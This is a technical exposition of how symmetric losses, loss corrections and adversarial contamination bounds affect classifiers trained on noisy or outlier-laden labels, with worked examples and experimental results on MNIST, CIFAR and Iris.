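Experiments with neural networks match the theorem in some cases but not in others. Ghosh and colleagues (2017) trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten classes, and averaged the results over six runs. Under 60% uniform noise, accuracy on clean test data fell from 99.2% to 98.0% for networks trained with mean absolute error, and from 99.4% to 58.9% for those trained with cross-entropy. On the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy with mean absolute error fell from 78.1% to 53.3%.

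They suggest that performance drops on such datasets because the best achievable risk is high or because there are too few examples. Under uniform noise, only the second explanation is consistent with the theorem, which holds however high the best achievable risk is. Performance could also drop because the training procedure fails to find the minimiser.

### One kind of noise, two thresholds

Uniform noise can be written as a mixture in two ways, each with its own threshold. In one, Q contains only wrong labels and λ is the flip rate η. The outlier risk is then (C − R_D(f))/(K − 1), which decreases linearly in R_D(f) with slope −b, where b = 1/(K − 1). The loss therefore tolerates the noise when λ < 1/(1 + b) = 1 − 1/K.

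Alternatively, Q may contain ordinary inputs with labels drawn uniformly from all K classes. The expected loss on such an outlier is the average of the losses over the K labels. For a symmetric loss this is C/K for every classifier, which gives

R_λ(f) = λC/K + (1 − λ)R_D(f).

Now any λ below 1 is tolerable. The two results agree, since redrawing every label produces a flip rate of 1 − 1/K. When Talak and colleagues write that mean absolute error tolerates any outlier fraction below 1 − 1/K, their λ corresponds to the flip rate.

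### Outliers from anywhere, with random labels

The version with redrawn labels also covers outliers that have no correct class. The constant C/K comes from summing the loss over all labels, and for a symmetric loss that sum is the same for every output, whichever input produced it. The inputs in Q can therefore be leopards, blank images or random pixels without changing the minimiser for any λ below 1. With ten classes, the expected mean absolute error on such outliers is always 1.8.

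The guarantee requires the outlier labels to be uniform and independent of the input. If an image search returns photographs of leopards and labels them all "cat", the outlier risk is the expected loss on those photographs measured against the label "cat", which differs from one classifier to another.

The leopards may still be harmless if they look unlike every clean photograph and the model class is unrestricted. The classifier can then label leopards "cat" without changing its outputs on clean inputs, so the clean and outlier risks share a minimiser. With a restricted model class, such as linear classifiers, fitting the leopards may shift the boundary between cats and dogs.

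Where the outliers lie can therefore matter as much as how many there are. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different family of losses in statistical inference. Its bound on how far outliers move the population minimiser depends on how much the outliers overlap with regions where the model's density is high.

In an early experiment, Sukhbaatar, Bruna and colleagues (2014), in *Training Convolutional Networks with Noisy Labels*, added unrelated images to the CIFAR-10 training photographs. They took the images from Tiny Images, a collection covering about 75,000 classes, and gave each one of the ten CIFAR-10 labels at random. Even a large number of these outliers did not significantly reduce the accuracy of an ordinary neural network.

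They then repeated the test on a larger scale, keeping 600,000 correctly labelled ImageNet photographs and adding up to 1.2 million randomly labelled ones from a wider collection of 22,000 categories. Outliers therefore made up as much as two thirds of the training data. The ordinary network was again quite robust.

Flipped labels did more damage. When trained on 600,000 correctly labelled ImageNet photographs, the network had an error rate of 48.5%. Adding 600,000 mislabelled photographs raised it to 53.7%.

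A shared minimiser explains the robustness to outliers better than the theorem for symmetric losses, which does not apply because these networks minimised cross-entropy, a loss that is not symmetric. Here, a shared minimiser is a classifier that minimises the risk both with and without the outliers. If an input resembles nothing in the clean data and its label is uniformly random over K classes, the output with the lowest expected cross-entropy assigns probability 1/K to every class. A flexible network can learn this output for the outliers while keeping its confident outputs for clean photographs.

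*Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* (2021) supports this explanation with a more direct comparison, adding two kinds of randomly labelled pictures to the clean CIFAR-10 training set. Pictures from outside the ten classes gradually became harmless as their number grew, whereas pictures from within the ten classes consistently lowered accuracy. The random labels on pictures from within the classes compete with correct labels on similar inputs. With an unrestricted model class and unlimited data, uniform random labels would leave the most probable class unchanged, so the lost accuracy must come from the finite sample or the training procedure.

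### Outliers that outvote the correct labels

All of these guarantees fail if Q can be any distribution. Suppose white cats make up 4% of the clean photographs, λ = 0.1, and every outlier is a photograph of a white cat labelled "dog". Correctly labelled white cats then make up 0.9 × 0.04 = 3.6% of the training data and mislabelled ones make up 10%, so about 74% of the white cats are labelled "dog".

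With an unrestricted model class, the minimisers under mean absolute error, 0-1 loss and cross-entropy all predict "dog" for every outlier. The symmetry condition does not prevent this because the outliers' labels are not uniformly distributed over the classes.

Outliers that all carry the same wrong label can outnumber the correctly labelled points in any region whose share m of the clean data satisfies (1 − λ)m < λ, or m < λ/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.1, this means any region containing less than 11.1% of the clean data. The resulting increase in error on clean data equals m. Outliers in a region with no clean data determine the predicted label there but don't increase this error, at least if the model class is unrestricted.

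No loss function can recognise such outliers in general. Suppose that striped animals make up λ/(1 − λ) of the clean photographs, which is one ninth at λ = 0.1. In one world these animals are cats, and the outliers are photographs of them labelled "dog". In another they are dogs, and the outliers are photographs of them labelled "cat". Everything else is the same.

| Share of the training data | Striped animals are cats | Striped animals are dogs |
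|---|---|---|
| Striped, label "cat" | 0.10 (clean) | 0.10 (outliers) |
| Striped, label "dog" | 0.10 (outliers) | 0.10 (clean) |
| All other photographs | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The training data have the same distribution in both worlds, so more examples, a different loss or a different training algorithm would not help to tell them apart. A classifier that gives all striped animals the same label is wrong about at least 11.1% of the clean photographs in one of the worlds. Choosing between "cat" and "dog" by a coin toss lowers the worst expected error from striped animals to 5.6%, but the classifier then has that expected error in both worlds.

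If minimising a loss on clean data would give the correct classifier in both worlds, the loss fails the equal-accuracy definition in at least one of them. Its minimisers on the contaminated data are the same in both worlds, and no classifier is correct in both. The argument applies to every loss except those that don't give the correct classifier even on clean data, such as the loss that is always zero.

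The argument applies beyond photographs and classification. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) states it in terms of total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If that distance is at most λ/(1 − λ), a fraction λ of arbitrary outliers can make the two distributions indistinguishable. In the example, the clean distributions assign probabilities of one ninth and zero to "striped, label 'cat'", so their distance is exactly at this limit.

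There is also a limit to the damage. Let f_λ be the minimiser of the contaminated risk under the 0-1 loss. Its contaminated risk is no higher than that of f*, and rearranging this inequality gives

R_D(f_λ) − R_D(f*) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × (R_Q(f*) − R_Q(f_λ)) ≤ λ/(1 − λ).

The last step holds because an error rate lies between 0 and 1. Arbitrary outliers can raise the clean error rate of this minimiser by at most 1.0 percentage point at λ = 0.01, 5.3 at λ = 0.05, 11.1 at λ = 0.1 and 25 at λ = 0.2. This guarantee is much weaker than noise tolerance, but no loss can guarantee a smaller increase for a deterministic classifier when the best clean error rate is zero.

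### Malicious errors

The same limit appears in an older branch of learning theory. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, study a learner that requests positive and negative examples of an unknown concept. With probability λ, an adversary answers the request with any example it chooses. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the concept, the data distribution and the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li prove that the learner can reach an error rate below ε on both positive and negative examples only if λ < ε/(1 + ε), or equivalently ε > λ/(1 − λ), whatever the algorithm and however many examples it uses.

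Their proof also constructs two cases that look the same to the learner. It uses two possible concepts and four points, u, v, w and x. The point u belongs only to the first concept, w only to the second, v to both and x to neither. If the first concept is the true one, genuine positive examples are u with probability ε and v otherwise, and the adversary always supplies w. If the second is true, u and w swap roles.

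For ε = 0.1 and λ = 1/11, the learner receives u and w about 9.1% of the time each and v about 81.8% of the time, whichever concept is true. A similar construction hides the difference in the negative examples. If λ is larger, the adversary can behave honestly some of the time.

For each kind of request, the adversary in this proof supplies the same point every time, so a fixed outlier distribution can do the same damage. The difficulty arises because Q can be chosen freely, not because the adversary can react to the learner.

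Malicious errors are much harder to tolerate than random label flips. Kearns and Li cite a result of Angluin and Laird that some classes of logical formulas remain efficiently learnable at any constant rate of random flips below one half. With malicious errors, a learner that must reach 90% accuracy cannot tolerate even a rate of 10%.

An adversary who can also remove correct examples does more damage. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare malicious noise with "nasty" noise, in which the adversary sees the whole dataset before choosing which examples to corrupt. They describe malicious noise as adding bad examples, much as a mixture does, and nasty noise as removing good ones before adding bad ones. Under mild conditions, the lowest error achievable by a classifier that doesn't use randomness is λ/(1 − λ) with malicious noise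 and 2λ with nasty noise, or 11.1% and 20% at λ = 0.1.

Flipping a label both removes a correct example and adds a wrong one. Suppose 20% of the photographs are in a region that contains only cats and dogs, and half of the labels there are switched from one animal to the other, with no flips elsewhere. The average flip rate is only 10%, but the labels in that region no longer distinguish cats from dogs. Uniform noise at the same average rate would not change the minimiser of a symmetric loss.

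## When the noise depends on the class or the input

The uniform-noise theorem relies on every input having the same flip rate. Suppose instead that each input x has its own flip rate η_x, while the wrong labels still fall evenly on the other K − 1 classes. For a symmetric loss, the expected loss at x on noisy labels is

Cη_x/(K − 1) + w(x) L(f(x), y), where w(x) = 1 − Kη_x/(K − 1).

Under uniform noise, w(x) is the same everywhere, so it comes out of the expectation and multiplies the whole clean risk. Now it varies with x and has to stay inside:

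R_η(f) = constant + E[w(x) L(f(x), y)].

The noisy risk is therefore a clean risk that weights some inputs less than others. With two classes, the weight is w(x) = 1 − 2η_x, so a mistake on an input with a 40% flip rate counts a fifth as much as a mistake on an input whose label is always correct. If every classifier in the model class makes some mistakes, the minimiser of the noisy risk may make more mistakes than another classifier in the class, but on inputs with noisier labels and therefore smaller weights.

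### Zero clean risk

This trade-off disappears if some classifier f* has a clean risk of zero. If the loss is never negative, f* then has zero loss on essentially every input, so the weighted average of its losses is also zero. No classifier can do better as long as every weight is positive, which means η_x < (K − 1)/K for all x. Manwani and Sastry proved this for the 0-1 loss with two classes, and Ghosh and colleagues extended it in 2017 to symmetric losses with any number of classes.

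If the lowest clean risk is ρ > 0, a weaker guarantee remains. Let η_max be the highest flip rate and w_min = 1 − Kη_max/(K − 1) the smallest weight. The noisy minimiser f*_η has the lowest weighted risk, and no weight exceeds 1, so

w_min R(f*_η) ≤ E[w(x) L(f*_η(x), y)] ≤ E[w(x) L(f*(x), y)] ≤ ρ.

Dividing by w_min gives R(f*_η) ≤ ρ/(1 − Kη_max/(K − 1)). For two classes and flip rates of up to 40%, the bound is 5ρ, so a best error rate of 3% could become 15%. For flip rates of up to 49%, the bound is 50ρ.

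The bound is pessimistic when the flip rates are similar, because it uses only the highest one. Replacing the upper limit of 1 with the largest weight, w_max, improves the factor to w_max/w_min. With two classes and flip rates between 30% and 40%, the factor is 2 instead of 5. With equal flip rates it is 1, consistent with the uniform-noise theorem.

Smooth losses rarely reach zero. The sigmoid loss, for example, is positive even for a classifier that gets everything right. In their 2014 paper, Ghosh and colleagues address this by using a steeper loss, 1/(1 + exp(βy f(x))) with a large β. They prove that if a classifier in the model class separates the two clean classes perfectly, a large enough β makes the loss tolerant of any flip rates below one half. They choose β separately for each competing classifier, so a single value may not work for an infinite model class. A single β does work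 for finitely many data points if some classifier gets them all right with scores at least γ from zero. That classifier's loss is at most exp(−βγ) at every point, whereas any classifier that gets a point wrong has a loss of at least one half there.

### Noise that depends on the class

Wrong labels seldom fall evenly on the other classes, since people mistake cats for dogs more often than for horses. Let η_ij be the probability that an example of class i receives the wrong label j, and η_i the total probability of a wrong label. The 2017 paper by Ghosh and colleagues proves that a symmetric loss tolerates class-conditional noise if the lowest clean risk is zero, the loss always lies between 0 and C/(K − 1), and

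η_ij < 1 − η_i for every class i and every wrong label j.

The last condition requires the correct label to be more common than any single wrong one. If 40% of cat photographs keep their correct label, 30% are labelled "dog" and 30% are labelled "horse", the condition holds even though most of the labels are wrong. If all the wrong labels are "dog", more than 50% of the labels must be correct. Ghosh and colleagues call such a noise matrix "diagonal dominant", but that term usually has a stricter meaning, which requires the correct label to be more common than all the wrong ones combined.

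To prove the theorem, take an example of class i and use the symmetry condition to replace L(f(x), i) by C minus the losses for the other labels. The expected noisy loss becomes

C(1 − η_i) − Σ (1 − η_i − η_ij) L(f(x), j), summed over all j ≠ i.

Every factor in parentheses is positive, so this is lowest when the loss for each wrong label is as high as possible, which is C/(K − 1). The classifier f* achieves this because its loss for the correct label is zero. The other K − 1 losses therefore sum to C, and since none can exceed C/(K − 1), each must equal it. The argument treats each input separately, so it also covers input-dependent noise if the correct label is the most probable one for every input.

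Wang and colleagues prove a bound for losses that are only roughly symmetric. They consider losses that depend only on u_y and define the variation ratio v as the steepest slope of the loss divided by its shallowest. If the loss is rescaled so that its shallowest slope is 1, and the best classifier fits every clean label perfectly, then the excess clean risk under class-conditional or input-dependent noise is at most (1 + c/a)(v − 1). Here c is the average probability of a correct label, and a is the smallest amount by which the correct label's probability exceeds that of any wrong label. Mean absolute error has v = 1, so its bound is zero, which agrees with the theorem.

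For other losses the bound is often too loose to be useful. Since a cannot exceed c, the bound is at least 2(v − 1). For the exponential loss exp(−u_y), v = e, so the bound is at least 3.4, which is more than the rescaled loss can vary (1.7).

Experiments with class-conditional noise have gone both ways. When Ghosh and colleagues corrupted the MNIST digits with random matrices that met their condition, networks trained with mean absolute error reached 97.1% accuracy and those trained with cross-entropy only 57.8%. Lemire Paquin and colleagues found the opposite order on CIFAR-10 at the higher class-conditional rates, where labels flip to a similar class:

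| Noise on CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 88.8% |
| Uniform, 40% | 69.7% | 84.3% |
| Class-conditional, 20% | 85.8% | 84.5% |
| Class-conditional, 30% | 81.1% | 66.6% |
| Class-conditional, 40% | 75.4% | 58.7% |

Even in the last row the correct label outnumbers the wrong one by three to two, so the noise meets the theorem's condition. Either the lowest clean risk is not close enough to zero or training does not find the minimiser. The correct label's lead is also much smaller than under uniform noise. At a 40% flip rate with ten classes, the correct label leads each wrong one by 0.56 in probability if the noise is uniform, but if all the wrong labels belong to one class, it leads that class by only 0.20.

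### A straight line and a curved boundary

Manwani and Sastry show by example that the 0-1 loss can fail to be noise-tolerant when the clean risk is not zero. The data are 16 equally likely points in the plane, and the correct label is the sign of x₁² + x₂, so the true boundary is a parabola. The classifier, however, must be a straight line. The best line on clean labels is x₂ = −5, which misclassifies two points (9 and 10). The line 15.5x₁ + 8x₂ + 10 = 0 misclassifies four (3, 5, 7 and 10).

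Now suppose the label of point 9 flips with probability 0.125 and the labels of points 3, 5 and 7 each flip with probability 0.4. The other points can have any flip rate below one half, because the two lines differ only on points 3, 5, 7 and 9.

| Point | Flip rate | Weight 1 − 2η_x | Horizontal line | Slanted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.125 | 0.75 | wrong | right |
| 3, 5 and 7 | 0.4 | 0.2 each | right | wrong |
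| Weighted mistakes | | | 0.75 | 0.60 |

On clean labels, the slanted line makes four mistakes and the horizontal line makes two. On noisy labels, the slanted line's expected error rate is lower by 0.15/16, or about 0.9 percentage points. The horizontal line therefore no longer minimises the risk on noisy labels, and if no other line makes only two mistakes on clean labels, the line that does minimise it is less accurate on clean labels than the horizontal line. This can happen even when every flip rate is below one half.

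### Thirty-six points on a circle

Squared error can fail even when a straight line separates the clean classes. In Manwani and Sastry's second example, 36 points lie 10 degrees apart on a circle around the origin, starting at 5 degrees. The 18 points in the upper half are labelled +1 and the rest −1. The classifier is linear and its boundary passes through the origin. On clean labels, the best weights are (0, 1.27), which make the boundary horizontal and classify every point correctly.

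The noise affects the six points from 15 to 65 degrees and the six opposite them, with a flip rate of 0.4. The average label at these points shrinks from ±1 to ±0.2 but stays at ±1 elsewhere. Uniform noise would leave the direction of the weights unchanged, but this uneven shrinkage changes them to about (−0.39, 0.95), and the boundary tilts by about 22 degrees. (Manwani and Sastry print (−0.342, 0.988), which corresponds to a flip rate of 0.35 and gives the same predictions.)

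The tilted boundary misclassifies the points at 5, 15, 185 and 195 degrees, so accuracy falls from 1 to 32/36. The points at 5 and 185 degrees always had correct labels. An unrestricted model class would avoid these errors, because it could output ±0.2 at the noisy points and ±1 at the others.

Fisher's linear discriminant, which is related to least squares, tolerates noise that depends only on the class. It finds its direction from the difference between the average inputs of the two classes and places its threshold at the average of all inputs. Class-conditional noise mixes the two groups, which moves their averages closer together along the same line, but the overall average stays the same because it does not depend on the labels. The classifier is therefore unchanged if the two flip rates sum to less than 1, even when the rates are unknown.

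### The Iris experiment

Manwani and Sastry also tested input-dependent noise on the Iris data, using the same linear classifiers as in their uniform-noise experiment. They divided the flowers into four quadrants by the first two measurements and gave each quadrant its own flip rate. The table shows percentage accuracy on the original labels, with standard deviations over ten noisy versions of the data.

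| Flip rates by quadrant | 0-1 loss | Squared error | Log loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 97.5 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| 15, 20, 25, 30% | 96.5 ± 1.5 | 91.3 ± 1.5 | 91.7 ± 2.1 | 89.7 ± 3.2 |
| 30, 25, 20, 15% | 97.0 ± 1.0 | 85.8 ± 5.1 | 85.9 ± 5.1 | 82.5 ± 7.0 |

Performance with the 0-1 loss hardly drops, as the theorem predicts for classes that a linear classifier can separate. Reversing the order of the four rates lowers performance with each of the other losses by 5 to 7 points. Part of this drop may come from a difference in the number of wrong labels, since the quadrants need not contain equally many flowers. The experiment was an early illustration on an easy problem, which Manwani and Sastry chose because their only algorithm for minimising the 0-1 loss worked for linear classifiers.

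### Redefining the clean labels

When classes overlap, no classifier has a clean risk of zero. Manwani and Sastry argue that the zero-risk condition may still not be very restrictive, because we may take the most probable class of each input as its clean label and count every other label as noise. The best possible classifier, the Bayes classifier, then has an error rate of zero by definition. With two classes, the flip rate is below one half for every input except those where both classes are equally probable. The theorem then implies that minimising the 0-1 loss on the observed labels yields the Bayes classifier.

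That conclusion is correct, but it follows without the theorem. Under the redefinition, "noise" is just ordinary class overlap. The Bayes classifier by definition has the lowest error rate on the observed labels, so it minimises that error rate in any model class that contains it.

The model class must also contain the Bayes classifier, as Manwani and Sastry acknowledge in their conclusion. Their parabola example shows how important this condition is. The classes do not overlap and the clean labels match the Bayes classifier's, but straight lines cannot reproduce them.

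Redefining the labels also reduces how much further noise the theorem allows. Suppose careful labellers would call a blurred photograph "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40% of the time. Careless labelling then changes 30% of the "cat" labels to "dog" and 10% of the "dog" labels to "cat". Both rates are well below one half, but the photograph has the label "cat" with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46. If "cat" is the clean label by definition, its flip rate is 54%, and the theorem no longer applies.

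### Correcting the loss when the noise rates are known

For two classes with flip rates η₊ and η₋, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, calculate how far class-conditional noise moves the decision. The best classifier for the noisy labels predicts the positive class only when its clean probability exceeds

(1/2 − η₋)/(1 − η₊ − η₋).

If "cat" is the positive class and the rates are 30% and 10%, this threshold is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 instead of 1/2. Photographs with a clean probability of "cat" between 1/2 and 2/3, such as the blurred one, are therefore classified as dogs. Anyone who knows both rates can correct this shift, even if the clean risk is not zero.

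One way is to reweight a symmetric loss. In 2014, Ghosh and colleagues proved that multiplying the loss on every negative label by

k = (1 − η₊ + η₋)/(1 − η₋ + η₊)

makes the noisy risk equal to a positive multiple of the clean risk plus a constant, for any model class. In the example, k = 0.8/1.2 = 2/3. For the blurred photograph, predicting "dog" has an expected 0-1 loss of 0.46, and predicting "cat" now has one of 0.54 × 2/3 = 0.36 instead of 0.54. The minimiser therefore predicts "cat", as it would on clean labels. Natarajan and colleagues derive the same ratio for the 0-1 loss and extend the method to convex losses such as weighted logistic regression. That extension also needs a model class rich enough to come close to the best classifier.

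Their other method works for losses that are not symmetric. It replaces the loss by a corrected one whose average over the possible noisy labels equals the original loss on the correct label. With the rates above, the corrected losses are

- for the label "cat": 1.5 L(f(x), cat) − 0.5 L(f(x), dog)
- for the label "dog": 1.167 L(f(x), dog) − 0.167 L(f(x), cat).

Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.9 for "cat". Its cross-entropy is 0.105 for the label "cat" and 2.303 for "dog", and the corrected losses are −0.993 and 2.669. The label is "cat" 70% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.7 × (−0.993) + 0.3 × 2.669 = 0.105, the same as on clean data. The corrected losses are further apart than the original ones, so training needs more examples.

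Both corrections require only that η₊ + η₋ be less than 1, so one class could have 70% of its labels flipped if the other had fewer than 30% flipped. The theorem for uncorrected symmetric losses, by contrast, requires each rate to be below one half.

However, the assumed rates have to be right. Assuming 20% for both classes in the example makes k equal 1, so the reweighting does nothing. The corrected cross-entropy with these rates also leaves the threshold at 2/3, at least for an unrestricted model class. Natarajan and colleagues treat the rates as known in their theorems but tune them by cross-validation in their experiments.

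### Human labelling errors

Two rates, or even a full table of class-to-class rates, cannot describe mistakes that depend on the individual photograph. To study such mistakes, researchers use CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which contain the CIFAR photographs relabelled by crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. According to *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025), 40.2% of the CIFAR-100N labels are wrong. *LARP* (2025) reports 17.2% for the version of CIFAR-10N that uses the first label submitted for each image.

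Hu and Ma tested many losses on these labels and on artificial noise. The table shows some of their accuracies on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The artificial noise rate is 40%, close to the human noise rate. Generalised cross-entropy is a compromise between cross-entropy and mean absolute error. Normalised cross-entropy is cross-entropy divided by its sum over all labels, which makes it symmetric. BQF is one of Hu and Ma's own losses.

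| Loss | Uniform | Class-conditional | Artificial input-dependent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 40.0% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 49.7% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 57.5% | 41.9% | 58.0% | 51.6% |
| Normalised cross-entropy | 19.4% | 20.5% | 19.2% | 22.8% |
| Normalised cross-entropy plus a multiple of mean absolute error | 58.1% | 42.1% | 57.3% | 55.1% |
| BQF | 64.6% | 60.3% | 64.1% | 59.8% |

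Generalised cross-entropy beats cross-entropy by 17 points under uniform noise but by only 2 under human noise. BQF's lead falls from 25 points to 10. Much of the change comes from cross-entropy, which does almost 10 points better with human errors than with uniform ones. Perhaps people make most of their mistakes on photographs that are hard to classify, so the easy ones keep reliable labels.

The artificial input-dependent noise gives nearly the same results as uniform noise for every loss in the table, so it is a poor substitute for human error, at least in this experiment. The pattern on CIFAR-10 is similar but weaker. Generalised cross-entropy outperforms cross-entropy by 12 points at 20% uniform noise and by 7 points on the human labels, 17.2% of which are wrong.

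Symmetry alone predicts little about these results. Normalised cross-entropy is symmetric but comes last in every column. It reaches only 29.5% even on clean labels, so noise is not the main reason it does badly. On the same human labels, Lemire Paquin and colleagues report 54.3% for a symmetric loss that is linear in the network's raw scores. A symmetric combination of that loss with mean absolute error reaches 59.4%, which is almost as good as BQF.

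Changing the loss is also less effective than some other remedies. In tests by Wang and colleagues, DivideMix, which treats examples with suspicious labels as unlabelled, reached 71.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100N, and 71.9% when they replaced its cross-entropy with a more robust loss. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best point during training, whereas the results for losses alone come from the end. Even so, DivideMix beat the best loss in the table by more than 11 points, while the more robust loss added only 0.8 points to DivideMix.

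## Which losses qualify and what they give up

Symmetric losses lack some properties that make cross-entropy convenient. Cross-entropy gives linear models a convex training problem, trains a model's outputs to estimate probabilities, and produces large gradients on badly fitted examples. Much recent work on noise-tolerant losses aims to recover one of these properties without losing too much of the guarantee.

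### A catalogue of symmetric losses

With two classes labelled −1 and +1, many losses depend only on the margin z = y f(x), which is positive when the predicted class matches the label. Flipping the label changes the sign of z, so a loss φ(z) is symmetric if φ(z) + φ(−z) is the same for every z. The table compares this sum at two margins.

| Loss | φ(z) | z = 0.5 and −0.5 | z = 3 and −3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
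| 0-1 | 1 if z < 0, ½ if z = 0, else 0 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^z) | 0.378 + 0.622 | 0.047 + 0.953 | 1 |
| Ramp | (1 − z)/2, cut off at 0 and 1 | 0.25 + 0.75 | 0 + 1 | 1 |
| Unhinged | 1 − z | 0.5 + 1.5 | −2 + 4 | 2 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | 0.5 + 1.5 | 0 + 4 | varies |
| Log loss | ln(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.474 + 0.974 | 0.049 + 3.049 | varies |

The unhinged loss is the hinge loss without the cut-off at zero, and that cut-off is all that stops the hinge loss from being symmetric. (Van Rooyen and colleagues, who proved its noise tolerance, print the constant as 0 instead of 2, which makes no difference to the result.)

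Mean absolute error, 2 − 2u_y, qualifies for any number of classes K because its values over the K possible labels sum to a constant, 2K − 2. With two classes and u_y = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), it equals 2/(1 + e^z), which is twice the sigmoid loss.

The unhinged loss also has a version for K classes. If z_k is the score for class k before the softmax, the loss for label y is the average of all K scores minus z_y. If the scores are 3.8 for "cat", 1.4 for "dog" and 0 for "horse", the average is 1.73, so the losses for those labels are −2.07, 0.33 and 1.73, which sum to zero. Lemire Paquin and colleagues obtain this loss by removing the label-independent part of cross-entropy.

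Symmetry is easy to achieve, but it doesn't make a loss useful. Normalised cross-entropy, for example, divides the cross-entropy for the given label by the sum of the cross-entropies for all labels, so its values across the labels always sum to 1. If the label is "cat", an output of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for cat, dog and horse has a loss of 0.017. An output of about (0.30, 0.70, 10⁻⁴⁰) wrongly predicts dog, yet its loss is only 0.013. A network can therefore reduce this loss by making one irrelevant class extremely improbable, without learning to predict the right one. This may partly explain why normalised cross-entropy does so badly on CIFAR-100 even with clean labels.

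### Symmetry and convexity

A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. If a linear classifier is trained with a convex loss, every local minimum of the training objective is a global minimum. The 0-1, sigmoid and ramp losses are not convex, and neither is mean absolute error as a function of the raw scores.

A symmetric loss satisfies φ(z) = C − φ(−z). If φ is convex, the right-hand side is concave, so φ is both and must be a straight line. A sloping line falls without limit in one direction, so the only symmetric losses that are convex and bounded below are constants. The unhinged loss is therefore the only useful convex symmetric loss, up to scaling and added constants. Lemire Paquin and colleagues prove the same for K classes, provided that the loss treats all classes alike and never increases as the labelled class's score rises.

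Convexity matters for linear models and for boosting, a method that adds up many simple classifiers. It matters less for neural networks, because their training problem is not convex in the weights under any of these losses.

### Three points that defeat every convex potential

Long and Servedio's 2010 theorem about log loss and linear classifiers applies to every convex potential. A convex potential is a convex, continuously differentiable function of the margin that never increases, has a negative slope at zero and approaches zero as the margin grows. Log loss is one example, and the exponential loss that the boosting algorithm AdaBoost minimises is another. The definition excludes the hinge loss, which has a kink, and squared error, which rises for margins above 1.

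Long and Servedio (2021) point out in *The perils of being unhinged* that, for any convex potential and any flip rate between 0 and one half, three points can be placed so that every minimiser of the noisy risk has a clean error rate of one half.

Sypherd, Stromberg and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothly Giving up*, describe the points and work out an example. All of them have the correct label +1, and the classifier is the sign of w·x. The weights w = (1, 0) get everything right. With a third of the labels flipped, however, log loss has its minimum at w = (0.79, 1.41), which gives these scores:

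| Point | Share of the data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1/4 | 0.79 |
| (0.05, −0.05) | 1/2 | −0.03 |
| (0.05, 0.25) | 1/4 | 0.39 |

The flipped labels cause errors by limiting the first weight. At this flip rate, the best score for any point on its own is ln 2, or about 0.69, which corresponds to a probability of 2/3 for the label +1. The point (1, 0) keeps the first weight near that value. If the second weight were zero, the other points would score only 0.04. Increasing the second weight raises the score of (0.05, 0.25) five times as fast as it lowers the score of (0.05, −0.05). This reduces the total loss at first, but by the time the two effects balance, half of the data have negative scores. With clean labels, nothing limits the first weight, so it can grow until every score is large.

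### How the unhinged loss escapes, and where it fails

The unhinged loss is not a convex potential because it has no lower bound. Its risk for a linear classifier is 1 − w·E[yx], which has no minimum unless training limits the length of w. With such a limit, the best w points in the direction of E[yx], the average of the inputs after each is multiplied by its label. Uniform noise multiplies this average by 1 − 2η, which changes its length but not its direction, so the classifier stays the same. On the three points above, the direction is (1.15, 0.15), and all three scores are positive.

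Long and Servedio replied in 2021 with another set of points, again all labelled +1. A quarter of the data are at (1, 0), a quarter at about (0.05, 0.999) and half at (0.05, −0.1). The weights (1, 0) still classify everything correctly, but the average input is (0.288, 0.200), which gives the third point a negative score. Minimising the unhinged loss therefore misclassifies half of the data even with clean labels. This happens because increasing the score of an already correct point reduces the loss just as much as correcting a mistake.

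The table gives the clean-label accuracy of linear classifiers trained on both datasets. Where the risk has no finite minimiser, the entry is the limit of the accuracy as the risk approaches its lowest value.

| Loss | 2010 points, clean | 2010 points, one third flipped | 2021 points, clean | 2021 points, one third flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Squared error | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
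| Unhinged | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Sigmoid | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In both cases, squared error and the unhinged loss are as accurate with noisy labels as with clean ones, but sometimes only because they fail with either kind of label. The sigmoid loss succeeds throughout if the training algorithm finds its minimum, which is harder to guarantee because the loss is not convex.

These datasets are designed to be difficult, and Long and Servedio acknowledge that other researchers have obtained reasonable accuracy with the unhinged loss on natural data. Van Rooyen and colleagues also prove that the solution for any twice-differentiable convex potential approaches the unhinged solution when the penalty on the squared length of the weights is strong enough. The penalty keeps the scores near zero, where the loss is almost a straight line. Strong regularisation can therefore make log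 loss more robust, but it also gives the classifier the weaknesses of the unhinged loss.

### Mean absolute error does not estimate probabilities

Fix an input and let p_k be the probability that its label is k. The expected mean absolute error of an output u is

Σ p_k(2 − 2u_k) = 2 − 2p·u.

The loss is lowest when p·u is highest. Since p·u is a weighted average of the values p_k, it cannot exceed the largest of them, and it reaches that value only if u puts all its mass on the most probable class. (If several classes tie, u can divide its mass among them in any way.)

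Suppose a blurred photograph shows a cat with probability 0.40, a dog with probability 0.35 and a horse with probability 0.25. Outputting these probabilities gives an expected loss of 1.31, whereas outputting (1, 0, 0) gives 1.20. The minimiser therefore assigns "cat" a probability of 1, although this answer is wrong 60% of the time.

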